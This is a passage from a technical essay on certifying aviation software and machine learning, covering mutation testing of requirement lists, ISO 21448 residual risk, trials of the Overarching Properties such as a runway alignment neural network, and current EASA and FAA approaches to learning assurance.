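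Bloomfield and Rushby show how much the assumption of independence can matter when assessors combine two pieces of evidence. If each piece justifies 49% confidence in a claim, the two together justify about 74% if they are independent. But the true figure could be as low as 49% if both remove the same doubts, or as high as 98% if they remove entirely different ones. A project that can afford two hazard analyses therefore has reason to use different techniques and people with different experience, rather than do the same analysis twice.

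### Seeding faults to test a formal list

When the properties are precise enough for a computer to check, engineers can test the list itself. They start with a program they believe to be correct, make many copies with one small deliberate fault in each, and check whether every faulty copy, or mutant, violates at least one property. A mutant that has all the properties shows that the list permits a fault. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) gives the usual score for a set of tests, and the same formula works for a list of properties:

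score = mutants detected ÷ (valid mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant is a changed program that behaves exactly like the original, so no property should reject it.

Suppose the list for the altitude alert starts with two properties. Under A, the alert sounds only when armed. Under B, it sounds whenever it is armed and the aircraft is below the minimum altitude. The engineers then add C, under which it sounds whenever it is armed and the aircraft will be below the minimum in five seconds. Finally, they add D, under which it sounds only if the aircraft is below the minimum now or will be in five seconds.

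| Seeded fault | A and B | A, B and C | A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" instead of "and" after "armed" | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Present altitude must be above the minimum, not below | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Plus sign in the predicted altitude | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Prediction for one second ahead instead of five | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| No prediction at all | Missed | Detected | Detected |
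| Alert sounds whenever it is armed | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Program checks the two altitudes in reverse order | Equivalent | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| Score | 2 of 6 (33%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |

The sixth fault, an alert that never stops, satisfies properties B and C because they specify only when the alert must sound. If the engineers had not thought to seed this fault, they would have scored 100% without property D.

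The full list of four properties determines exactly when the alert sounds, so checking the program against it will catch any fault that changes this. But if crews need an alert that looks eight seconds ahead, a version that does so will sometimes sound when the aircraft will not be below the minimum within five seconds, which violates D. Fault seeding would count this improvement as a fault and credit the list with detecting it. The method compares the list with the engineers' model of what the program should do, so it cannot reveal that the model is wrong.

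*MutDafny* (2025) describes a large experiment of this kind with Dafny, a language in which programmers write a specification alongside the program and a verifier tries to prove that the program meets it. The researchers seeded 118,458 faults in 794 programs. On average, the specification caught 82% of a program's seeded faults. The researchers examined undetected faults in 24 files and found five real weaknesses in the specifications. One specification was for a method that should return every element of one array that is not in another. It required every element returned to be in the first array and not in the second, but did not require all such elements to be returned, so an empty list always satisfied it. Properties B and C are one-sided in the same way, with the directions reversed.

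Checking the undetected faults takes a lot of work. Some reveal a weak property, others are equivalent mutants, and no algorithm can always distinguish the two. The artificial faults also have to resemble real ones. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants and a set of serious faults that developers had corrected. It found evidence that the artificial faults are linked to real ones, and that developers who see undetected mutants write more and better tests. These results are encouraging for coding mistakes but much less relevant to wrong requirements, which seem to cause most of the serious problems with flight software.

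### Managing what is still unknown

ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), is based on the assumption that any list will be incomplete. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the standard extends ISO 26262, which is mainly about malfunctions, to dangers from incomplete requirements or from the technical limits of a system that is working as designed. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four classes.

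| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Developers confirm that the system behaves safely | Developers change or restrict the system, then verify the result |
| Unknown | No action needed, but nobody can identify these scenarios in advance | Developers search for them and estimate the risk from those they have not found |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes how this process applies to a machine-learning component that brakes for pedestrians. When testing reveals a previously unknown hazardous scenario, the developers can deal with it. They then estimate how likely the car is to meet a hazardous scenario that is still unknown. If the remaining risk is too high, they modify the system and repeat the process.

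A team can find many new scenarios without making the car much safer. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the sizes of the four areas in the standard's diagrams represent the number of scenarios, not their risk. A team could discover a thousand rare scenarios and overlook one that occurs every winter. The standard therefore requires statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough.

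One well-known method, usually credited to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, estimates the chance of meeting a new kind of scenario from the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose a runway detector's developers record 10,000 approaches and sort them by weather, light and type of runway. If 20 combinations appear only once, the chance that the next approach will be of a new kind is about 20 ÷ 10,000, or 0.2%. Even if only one in ten of these unfamiliar approaches were hazardous, the detector would meet one about once in 5,000 approaches.

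The estimate depends on how finely the developers sort the approaches. If they record only "snow", they will not notice that low sun on fresh snow is a separate problem, but if they record every detail, each approach will be unique and the estimate will be useless. They also have to collect the approaches under the conditions the detector will meet in service.

ISO 21448 leaves many such choices to the developer. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but does not supply the number of hazardous scenarios or their probabilities. According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), the standard often uses the term "hazardous behaviour", which neither it nor ISO 26262 defines. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard and calculate quite different risks for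 the same car.

Monitoring after release can correct some of these errors. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that ISO 21448 requires developers to plan for this monitoring, and that they may have to check whether their pre-release estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. The advantage of service experience over every other method described here is that a dangerous event can occur even if nobody thought to list the property that would have prevented it.

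The obvious disadvantage is that people are already using the product. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a gradual approach that limits their exposure. Suppose assessors are 95% confident, before any testing, that a system has no critical faults. If it then runs for some number of hours without failing, they can statistically justify expecting about ten times as many further hours without a critical failure. At first they need confidence only in the first few aircraft and the first few months, and they can extend it as hours accumulate. They must still justify the initial 95%, and if it rests on an incomplete list of hazards, the early passengers bear the risk.

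Developers can learn more from service if they use measurements to check the assumptions behind their argument instead of waiting for accidents. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes using measurements called safety performance indicators to revise confidence in an argument while the system is in use. For the altitude alert, a suitable indicator would be how long crews take to recover after the alert sounds. If flight records showed that many crews needed seven or eight seconds, the developers would know that five was too few, even though the alert had met every requirement and no aircraft had yet hit the ground.

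## What happened when the Overarching Properties were tried?

The Overarching Properties have no service record yet, so the practical evidence about them comes from trials in which engineers tried to argue that a real or imagined product had Intent, Correctness and Innocuity.

### From fixed criteria to arguments

RESSAC (Re-Engineering and Streamlining the Standards for Avionics Certification), an open project at IRT Saint Exupéry in Toulouse, ran the earliest trials. It grew out of the same FAA initiative as the properties and had published a test-case specification by October 2016. In early 2017 it began preparing several case studies on the properties. Holloway notes that several RESSAC members also belonged to the working group that was writing the properties.

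The case studies ended in the summer of 2018 and led the working group to abandon its draft criteria for judging whether a product had the properties. Daw and Holloway do not describe the deficiencies that the studies found, but one may have been that specific criteria do not suit every product. For example, "Every requirement has a test on the aircraft's computer" is a sensible criterion for the altitude alert, but not for a tool that generates code on the ground. "The evidence is adequate" would suit both, but the assessor would still have to decide what is adequate. With an argument, the applicant proposes criteria for one particular product and has to defend them.

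Some people close to the project were already using assurance arguments. *Overarching Properties as means of compliance*, by Daw, Beecher and colleagues, describes a 2018 trial on a small demonstrator drone that used them to define the evaluation criteria. Berthon's *A Structured Assurance Case for Commercial Off-The-Shelf (COTS) Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)*, written for RESSAC, covers bought-in electronics, where the buyer often has little access to the maker's development records.

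### A drone that predicts its own motion

Daw and colleagues ran their own trial in 2021. The team came from Raytheon, the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, and NASA, and included Holloway. They tested the properties on part of a drone that steers around obstacles. The drone chooses a safe manoeuvre using an on-board model that estimates how it will move, given the weather, wear and faults.

DO-178C is a poor fit for such a model. It would require the team to break the model down into detailed requirements and test each one, but the intermediate values in the physics equations have no safety meaning of their own. Safety depends on whether the final estimates are accurate enough and arrive in time. The team therefore proposed that the applicant use the Overarching Properties for the model and existing standards for the rest of the drone.

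For Intent, they needed a record of what the model should do. They used a second, more detailed model that runs on the ground. Engineers calibrate it with test data from the real drone, and its users already accept it as accurate. It needs too much memory to fly, and the time it takes to produce an answer is unpredictable. The on-board model gives up some accuracy in exchange for predictable timing. The argument for Intent has five premises:

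- The ground model represents the drone's motion very accurately.
- The on-board model is as accurate as the drone's control system needs.
- The ground model serves as the reference for specifying the accuracy of each output.
- The requirements for abnormal inputs and numerical instability are correct and complete.
- The requirements cover all limits on memory and time.

The argument for Correctness resembles most of these. To check accuracy, the team compares the two models' outputs across the whole range of conditions in which the drone may fly. An output passes if the difference is within a cautious margin. Otherwise, a separate analysis has to show that the control system would still behave safely.

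The team named the drone's control module as the stakeholder whose needs the model must meet, whereas Holloway's stakeholders are people. This choice makes the desired behaviour much easier to define, because the control module's accuracy limits are already written down. But the rest of the project still has to show that those limits are right, because the argument about the model does not cover that.

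For Innocuity, the team first assumed that the model had no unwanted behaviour, then looked for defeaters and turned them into premises. They identified known problems that developers had left open in the release, and side effects of design choices, such as instability when a computer solves equations in small steps. The safety assessment had to cover all of these and find their effects acceptable. Another premise was that the software avoided common sources of surprises, including outside libraries, multitasking and machine learning. The team thought their treatment of the model might also work for machine learning, since nobody specifies a network's intermediate values either, but that would require dropping this premise.

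The team also worked out how an argument could fit into an ordinary project. The applicant would submit a planned version with the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, and the authority would raise objections until both sides agreed. A final version, with the evidence attached, would accompany the Software Accomplishment Summary. Between the two versions in the trial, the team mainly split the premise about timing into three: the timing estimate meets the deadline, the program stays within its share of the processor, and its execution is deterministic.

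One expert on arguments and one experienced certification specialist did most of the writing, and the team thought early users of the method would need the same combination. Engineers accustomed to DO-178C think in terms of activities, such as measuring the response time, but for an argument they had to write statements that are true or false, such as "the estimate arrives on time". The team found that diagrams were distracting during brainstorming and spreadsheets left too little room for definitions, so it settled on text with a simple diagram as an overview.

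Daw and colleagues worried that authorities might be overwhelmed if every applicant invented its own argument. They suggested creating a library of approved argument patterns and using the properties only where existing standards work badly. The CAA had done something similar when it published templates for SW01. A library would make assessment more consistent, but it would bring back some of the fixed criteria that the working group had abandoned. The trial concentrated on writing arguments, so it provides little evidence about whether two authorities would reach the same verdict on the same argument.

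### Level A against level D

The scheme requires stronger evidence of Intent at higher development assurance levels but does not specify how much stronger. In 2023 Daw, Beecher and Holloway examined this by comparing the arguments that one control system would need at level A and at level D. The system controls an auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies an aircraft with power when the main engines are off.

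Daw and Holloway cite the comparison as a sign that such arguments can scale with how critical a system is. The title of the 2023 paper, *Leveling Arguments: Easier Said Than Done*, suggests that this is difficult. An applicant could add premises at level A, or keep the same premises and support them with better evidence or more independent checks. Daw and Holloway offer no general rule for choosing between these options, so applicants and authorities would have to negotiate how arguments should differ between levels.

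### The first trials with machine learning

A General Electric (GE) team working for the FAA tried the properties on a neural network that monitors the battery in a backup power supply for flight recorders. The team worked at level D because a failure would have only minor consequences.

According to Daw and Holloway, the trial established Innocuity but could not fully show Intent or Correctness, because of doubts about whether the data were representative. Innocuity was probably easier to show because a wrong estimate of the battery's health does little harm. But a product needs all three properties, so an authority could not have approved even this level D monitor based on the argument.

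Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) give the GE team's own, more positive account in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. They write that the battery trial showed their approach to be viable and that its arguments sufficiently considered all the safety risks. Both accounts can be right, because an argument can list the correct premises even when nobody has the evidence for one of them. The trial was useful because it showed the team what evidence was missing.

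Researchers found similar gaps in ADIMA, a neural network for automated peripheral detection. Daw and Holloway report that applying the properties exposed difficulties in specifying the operational design domain and in deciding how much verification would be enough to cover it. Other approaches had left these difficulties implicit.

Varchev, Staudacher and colleagues (2025), in *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification*, compared arguments for three publicly available applications. Their three arguments shared some features, but the strategies differed with the technology and its use. They thought explicit arguments would help most when engineers cannot test a new technology in flight before certification, because an authority could compare how different applicants propose to show compliance.

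| System | What it does | Main support for the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Runway guidance | Uses camera images to guide a landing | Quality of the training data, performance measures, detection of unfamiliar inputs |
| Collision avoidance | Imitates a validated table of advice | Formal verification, with safety nets during operation |
| Engine monitoring | Combines learning with physics to track engine health | Evidence about the model's behaviour and about learning transferred from one setting to another |

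The most important difference seems to be whether engineers have a trustworthy reference to compare the network with. The collision avoidance network can be compared with its table, just as the drone's on-board model could be compared with the ground model, and physics provides a partial reference for the engine monitor. In these cases, much of the record of intended behaviour already exists. A camera system has no such reference for every image it may receive, so the argument has to rely on the data. A reference can also be wrong, and a network that imitated a faulty table perfectly would reproduce its faults.

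### A level A runway alignment system

Paul and colleagues then tried a much harder case, because the safety assessment for the battery monitor had been simple and they wanted to see whether their arguments would hold for catastrophic failure conditions. They invented a system that keeps an aircraft's nose aligned with the centre of the runway from touchdown to a controlled stop. Such a system might help if the pilots were incapacitated, as on Helios Airways flight 522 in 2005. They considered one version in which a human can override the autopilot and another with no human supervision, and assumed level A for both.

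The team had scored four candidate projects before choosing this one. The complexity of the AI, an existing implementation and the chance of publishing the results each had a weight of 9, while safety criticality had a weight of 1 and existing verification evidence a weight of 0. These weights are reasonable for developing an argument, but they mean the team did not select the system for the strength of its evidence.

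The design has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own perception unit, which contains an input filter and a neural network. The filter is meant to block images unlike those used in training. From each remaining image, the network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and the angle between them. A flight management system combines the three pairs of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

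### What the network learned from

The team took the network and its data from earlier public research. The images came from the X-Plane 11 flight simulator, in which a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan moved along one runway at Grant County International Airport. A simulated camera on its right wing took one image a second, in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under overcast skies.

Before an image reaches the network, software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 128 × 256 pixels. It then divides the picture into 128 squares and averages the 16 brightest pixels in each, which leaves a grid of 8 × 16 numbers. Finally, it adjusts the brightness so that the average is always 0.5. The original researchers kept the network small, with layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 units, so that they could analyse it with a verification tool.

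They trained four versions on images from one condition each, and a fifth on all 179,327 training images. Paul and colleagues used the fifth. The table gives each version's test loss, which combines the squared errors in position and angle, so lower is better.

| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
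| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The versions trained only on daytime images do very badly at night. The combined version, trained on all the data, does much better and even beats the version trained only on night images, but its loss at night is still four to six times as high as in the other conditions. Reporting only its average loss over all 26,396 test images, about 6.4, would hide this difference. Night is a foreseeable operating condition, so a real applicant would have to improve the network, show that its errors at night were tolerable, or prohibit its use after dark.

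The loss in the other three conditions is not strong evidence for level A either. The test images show the same simulated runway as the training images, so they provide little evidence of how the network would perform at another airport. They also all come from the camera on the right wing, and the proposed system has two other cameras with different views. Even if the test images were independent and the network had made no unacceptable error on any of them, the 3/t rule would support only an error rate below about one in 8,800 images.

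### The arguments for Intent and Correctness

Paul and colleagues wrote general arguments that could apply to many neural networks trained on labelled data. The arguments cover only the perception component, meaning the network and its filter. Other methods, such as DO-178C, would cover the rest of the aircraft's systems, including the software that shrinks the images. This division makes the argument manageable, but the applicant must ensure that the software processes images the same way in training, testing and flight. Otherwise, a property shown in testing may not hold in the aircraft.

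Paul and colleagues' argument for Intent has the premises that the requirements are correct, complete and verifiable, that the data used to develop the network suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples, and that nobody uses the network beyond what the stakeholders wanted. They put the premises about data under Intent because they regard what the network learns from its data as the equivalent of low-level requirements.

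Their example requirements show how demanding these premises are. One requires the perception unit to calculate the angle between the aircraft and the runway's centre line during approach and landing. It sets no permitted error and doesn't mention the distance from the centre line, which the network also estimates. It covers the approach, but the training images show an aircraft already on the runway. Paul and colleagues intended the requirements as illustrations, but a real argument for Intent would fail if these were the only requirements recorded.

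Another requirement is that the training data include all known input variations that could affect the output, except deliberate attacks. The team wrote it to reduce the risk that ordinary noise or distortion would cause the network to make errors. Because the requirement covers only known variations, developers can meet it and still omit one that nobody has thought of, such as low sun on fresh snow.

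The argument for Correctness concerns whether the component meets its requirements. Its premises cover the training process, the quality of a separate data set for final verification, and the results of that verification. The developers must not see the verification data, because they might tune the network to do well on it, and the verifiers must not use the development data. Engineers check the network twice, first after training and optimisation and then on the flight computer or a suitable substitute. Paul and colleagues believed these premises, together with those for the other two properties, were enough to find any shortcomings, but they had not tested this on a completed argument.

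### The argument for Innocuity

Engineers generally cannot point to the weights that produce an unwanted behaviour in a neural network, so Paul and colleagues replaced the search for unneeded parts with two main premises:

- The safety assessment has identified every failure condition of the component.
- Requirements on the component, or on the systems that receive its output, mitigate each of these failure conditions.

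If both are true, no part of the component, required or not, can compromise the safety assessment. This is broader than the original property and addresses the gap described earlier, in which a required network gives a wrong answer on an unforeseen image. Paul and colleagues count that answer as a failure condition if it could contribute to a failure at a higher level, even though such errors are normal for a trained network.

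The first premise is another claim of exhaustiveness. For the runway system, the team identified six failure conditions:

| Level | Failure conditions |
|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of steering; incorrect steering |
| Perception units | Loss of correction data; dangerously misleading correction data |
| Neural network | Errors caused by noise or distortion; inputs unlike the training data |

They state that this list is not exhaustive, because a full assessment was outside the scope of the project, and acknowledge that it is hard to prove such a list complete when a system operates in the real world. The argument for Innocuity is therefore valid in form, but one of its premises is not yet true of the example system. This means the coverage problem also arises when arguing that a system possesses a property.

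The second premise also raises difficulties. A perception unit cannot detect from its training data alone that its estimate for a new but ordinary image is wrong, so the team relied on comparing the three units. If all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles, the flight management system must announce that it cannot determine the aircraft's position on the runway. At one image a second, the rate at which the simulator collected the training data, this would take ten seconds, and an aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second would travel 300 metres. A real system would need a much faster cycle, or some other protection in the meantime.

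Comparing the units does not help if they make the same mistake. If the requirement is read literally, even two units that agree on a wrong answer would prevent the announcement. The cameras' different views should make some errors independent, but networks trained on the same data could share a weakness such as poor performance at night.

An announcement may not prevent a catastrophe either. It tells the crew that the data are unreliable, but the aircraft then has no correction data, which the safety assessment also classifies as catastrophic. A pilot may be able to take over, but in the version without human supervision, another system would have to steer.

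The argument needs only to show that suitable requirements exist for the flight management system. Showing that the system meets them is a separate task under the hybrid approach. This division is legitimate, but it means that a network's Innocuity can depend on equipment outside the network, so an authority could not apply the finding to another aircraft without checking that equipment.

Paul and colleagues presented the premises and explained what evidence would support them, but did not assemble that evidence for the runway system. They leave each project to plan how much evidence is enough for its level. They also list several unsolved problems, including how to define an abnormal image, how to test whether data are representative, how to detect a network's failures in operation, and how to express its errors as a failure probability. Without that probability, nobody can compare the network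 with the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

### Independence and approval

Most of the trials were easier than a real certification project in at least one respect. The runway system is hypothetical. For SAFEGUARD, a system that keeps drones out of forbidden areas, Graydon wrote the argument after the product existed. Such an argument can show whether existing evidence fits the three properties, but the developers did not have to plan their work around those properties or negotiate with an authority while building the system.

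People close to the initiative also wrote most of the arguments. Daw or Holloway co-wrote the studies behind seven of the 14 cases in their survey, and other members of the working group contributed to several of the rest. Inventors naturally try their own method first, and these inventors reported problems as well as successes. But their trials do not show that an ordinary company could write a sound argument, or that an assessor with no stake in the method would accept it.

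The QGen project seems to have come closest to a real approval. QGen is a tool that generates code from engineering models. In 2021 Daw and colleagues reported that Collins Aerospace and AdaCore were working to qualify it at the most demanding level for tools, with FAA oversight. Qualification would let developers rely on the tool's output without repeating some of their checks. Daw and Holloway included QGen in their survey four years later but did not report that the FAA had qualified it on the basis of the properties.

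They did not report an approval for any of the other products either. In 2021 Daw and colleagues hoped that the FAA would eventually issue an advisory circular recognising the properties as a means of compliance. In July 2026 Paul and colleagues wrote that the FAA and NASA were still considering the properties as the foundation for such a circular.

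## What do regulators accept for machine learning today?

The Overarching Properties are not yet an accepted means of compliance, so an applicant who wants to certify a neural network must show compliance another way. As of December 2026, EASA has detailed guidance that it is turning into rules, while the FAA agrees with each applicant on what evidence to provide. An industry standard meant to serve both authorities has missed its planned publication date. Both authorities are starting with models that stop learning before they enter service, in functions where an error would do limited harm.

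### Learning assurance

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, is the most detailed statement of what an authority expects. A Level 1 system helps a person decide or act, and a Level 2 system can act by itself while a person oversees it and can override it. These levels are separate from DALs. The guidance is not binding, but EASA can apply it to a project through a special condition or a certification review item, which records how the agency and an applicant will deal with a particular issue.

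Its central idea is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to models trained on data. The applicant must show with adequate confidence that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component performs as required, generalizes to new data and is robust. Ordinary development assurance still applies to the rest of the system. The table lists the steps, with examples for the runway detector.

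| Step | What the applicant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Defines what the component must do, its operational design domain and the quality of the data | Ranges for sun angle, rain and camera blur |
| Data management | Collects, labels and prepares the data, then divides them into training, validation and test sets | No test image appears in the other two sets |
| Learning management | Chooses the type of model, the training method and the acceptable results | Largest permitted error for a corner |
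| Training | Trains candidate models and compares them on the validation set | Networks of several sizes |
| Verification of learning | Evaluates the chosen model on the test set | Accuracy in rain and at night |
| Implementation | Converts the frozen model for the aircraft's computer | Weights rounded to save memory |
| Verification of the implemented model | Checks that the conversion has not harmed the model | The same test images, run on that computer |
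| Final verification | Checks the data and learning independently, then the component's requirements | Review by engineers who did not train the network |

EASA calls this a W-shaped process because it joins two Vs. The conventional V diagram of development runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. In the W, the first V runs down to training and up to verification of the trained model, and the second runs down to implementation and up to verification of the finished component.

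About half of the 15 objectives on learning concern how the trained model behaves, including its performance on the test set and its robustness. Learning assurance is therefore a process in which the applicant must demonstrate several properties of the model.

### Data, generalisation and robustness

EASA wants data sets to include all the relevant conditions (completeness) and to include them in the right proportions (representativeness). One way it suggests to check completeness is to divide the operational design domain into boxes and count the examples in each. If engineers describe a landing approach by five conditions and divide each into ten bands, they get 10⁵ = 100,000 boxes. An empty box for low sun over fresh snow would reveal a gap that testing on a few thousand random images would probably miss. But three more conditions would increase the number of boxes to 100 million, and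 a condition that nobody listed would have no boxes. EASA relies on experts to review whether the list is complete.

The agency commissioned a two-year research project to find better methods. In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that affect completeness and representativeness, drawing on over 80 references. They tried the most promising methods on three applications: transcribing air traffic control speech, spotting damage on aircraft and avoiding collisions. No method they tested could isolate even a few of the factors. The methods helped structure an assessment, but experts still had to interpret the results.

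Generalisation is a model's ability to perform as well on new data as it did in development. EASA requires the applicant to put a number on the possible difference. One formula it gives is a fuller version of the limit from statistical learning theory mentioned earlier:

limit = √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ N]

N is again the number of training examples, d replaces V as the measure of complexity, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With d = 100,000, ten million images and δ = 5%, the limit is about 0.23. This limit would allow a detector that was wrong on 1% of its training images to be wrong on up to 24% of images in service. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data.

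An applicant can instead use a large test set, which gives a limit that doesn't depend on the model's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, if there are 30,000 independent test images, the model's true error rate exceeds its test error rate by at most √(ln 20 ÷ 60,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, with 95% confidence. This still assumes that the test images represent conditions in service.

EASA distinguishes stability from robustness. A stable model gives similar answers when the input changes slightly, for instance from sensor noise, and the applicant must verify this across the whole operational design domain. Robustness concerns adverse conditions, so testers try snow and fog, images from outside the domain, and images designed to mislead the network. EASA considers formal methods promising for this, but notes they currently seem limited to local evaluations.

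EASA acknowledges that current technology may not be able to meet some of its objectives. It does not yet have acceptable methods for meeting several of them for the most critical functions. It will therefore initially accept supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples, only up to level C. The limit for unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data, is level D. EASA will not accept models that continue learning in service. Applicants also cannot assign a lower level to an item inside the machine-learning component, although they sometimes can do so in a conventional system with a redundant design.

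The level A runway alignment system described in the previous section would therefore not qualify. Several manufacturers have applied for approval of less critical systems. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer expected EASA to grant the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

### From guidance to European rules

EASA is turning this guidance into regulation through rulemaking task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four parts: a general framework, generic means of compliance, changes for the areas of aviation named in the EU's AI Act, and changes for other areas such as aerodromes. The task could affect 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks, from airworthiness to pilot licensing.

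EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA wrote in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The public had three months to comment, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. The second proposal matters to aircraft manufacturers because it would connect the new specifications to the airworthiness rules. In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal among its recent work but not a second. The same month, Ryan (2026) described the agency in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* as still moving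 towards requirements for specific areas.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of its guidance, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers Level 3 systems, which may operate with a person monitoring remotely or with nobody involved. These additions do not by themselves change the limits on criticality.

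### The joint industry standard

Since 2019, a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE, the European and American standards bodies, has been working on a standard for machine learning in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. If EASA and the FAA both accepted it, applicants could use the same means of compliance in Europe and the United States, as they do with DO-178C.

The draft's lifecycle resembles EASA's W-shaped process. It begins with the requirements and architecture of a "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. The applicant then manages the data, designs and trains the model, and verifies the results before implementing the design under the existing software and hardware standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers have to check after integration whether the implemented model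 still behaves like the trained one, because checks on individual items cannot show this.

Treating the model and its data processing as one unit prevents the processing from being overlooked. The argument in the runway alignment study left out the software that cropped and shrank the images. Under the draft, that software would be part of the constituent because the network cannot run without it.

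According to SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, the committee limited the first issue of the draft to supervised learning with frozen models, at assurance level C or below. For ground systems used in air traffic management, the draft goes one assurance level higher than EASA's guidance. The draft excludes human factors and information security, which separate groups are studying. An applicant who met all its objectives would still need other evidence that pilots can use the system safely and that attackers cannot corrupt it.

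The committee has also tried to measure coverage. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compares seven documents, including EASA's earlier guidance and the DEEL white paper, with the committee's list of learning assurance objectives. Only three covered more than half of the list. The team planned to update the objectives and improve the means of meeting them to bring the coverage score close to 100%. However, an objective missing from the committee's list would not lower any document's score.

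The standard is late. A first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The report on use cases, which would show applicants how to apply the standard, has slipped from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027.

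EASA worries that the standard may come too late for its rulemaking. It also wants the final text to apply to both aircraft and air traffic systems, and to reflect experience from a range of real projects.

### The FAA's objection

The FAA's more basic concern, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, is that the draft emphasises the process of developing a model over evaluation of the model that will fly. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its operational requirements. It expects applicants to write requirements based on these characteristics and show that the deployed system meets those requirements. The requirements in the last column are invented examples for the runway detector.

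| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the expected output in the modelling data | At least 99% of corners within 3 pixels of their labels |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Report no runway if ice covers the lens |
| Expected error | Statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | Average error below 2 pixels on new approaches |
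| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | 95% confidence that the true position lies within the stated margin |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | A 1% change in brightness moves a corner by at most 1 pixel |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid inputs | Images from every permitted combination of light and weather |

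This is much closer to property-based certification. The six characteristics are more concrete than the Overarching Properties because an engineer can measure most of them. But the limits for those measurements have to come from the system's requirements and the safety assessment, as they do for conventional software, not from the characteristics themselves. A detector could be precise, predictable and insensitive to noise and still be unsafe because its permitted error is too large for a landing.

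Behaviour is the hardest of the six to show. Testers can compare the output with labelled data inside the operational design domain, but they may have no such data outside it. Data completeness does not solve this, because it concerns only valid inputs.

The committee can reasonably reply that its August 2025 slides describe the draft as performance-based, with requirements for performance, data quality and process set at system level. The draft also requires applicants to verify the trained model and preserve its performance when they implement it. Both approaches would therefore produce many of the same test results. The disagreement is about how much those results can establish by themselves, and how much an authority should infer from an orderly development process.

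### A neural network that recommends a cruising level

The FAA has tested its approach on a real product, a Collins Aerospace function that recommends the best cruising altitude for an aircraft. Collins wanted to replace a computationally demanding algorithm with a small neural network. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice.

Collins began with a paper describing the network, its operational design domain, the training data and process, and test results showing that it met its requirements. The FAA evaluated this through an issue paper, a document it uses to settle questions that existing guidance does not cover. Collins and the FAA agreed on a means of compliance that applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. The network had to meet the usual assurance requirements even though it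 was only one part of the software.

Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that existing processes can accommodate new kinds of machine learning if the applicant provides good evidence. Cofer, one of the three, works for Collins, but the FAA's agreement supports a limited version of that conclusion, that the authority and an applicant can agree on evidence for a neural network at level D. An issue paper settles how to show compliance but does not approve the finished equipment.

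The cruise-level function was also a good choice for a first attempt, because engineers can presumably compare the network's recommendations with those of the algorithm it replaces. A runway detector has no such reference, so agreement on the cruise-level function does not settle the hardest questions about camera data.

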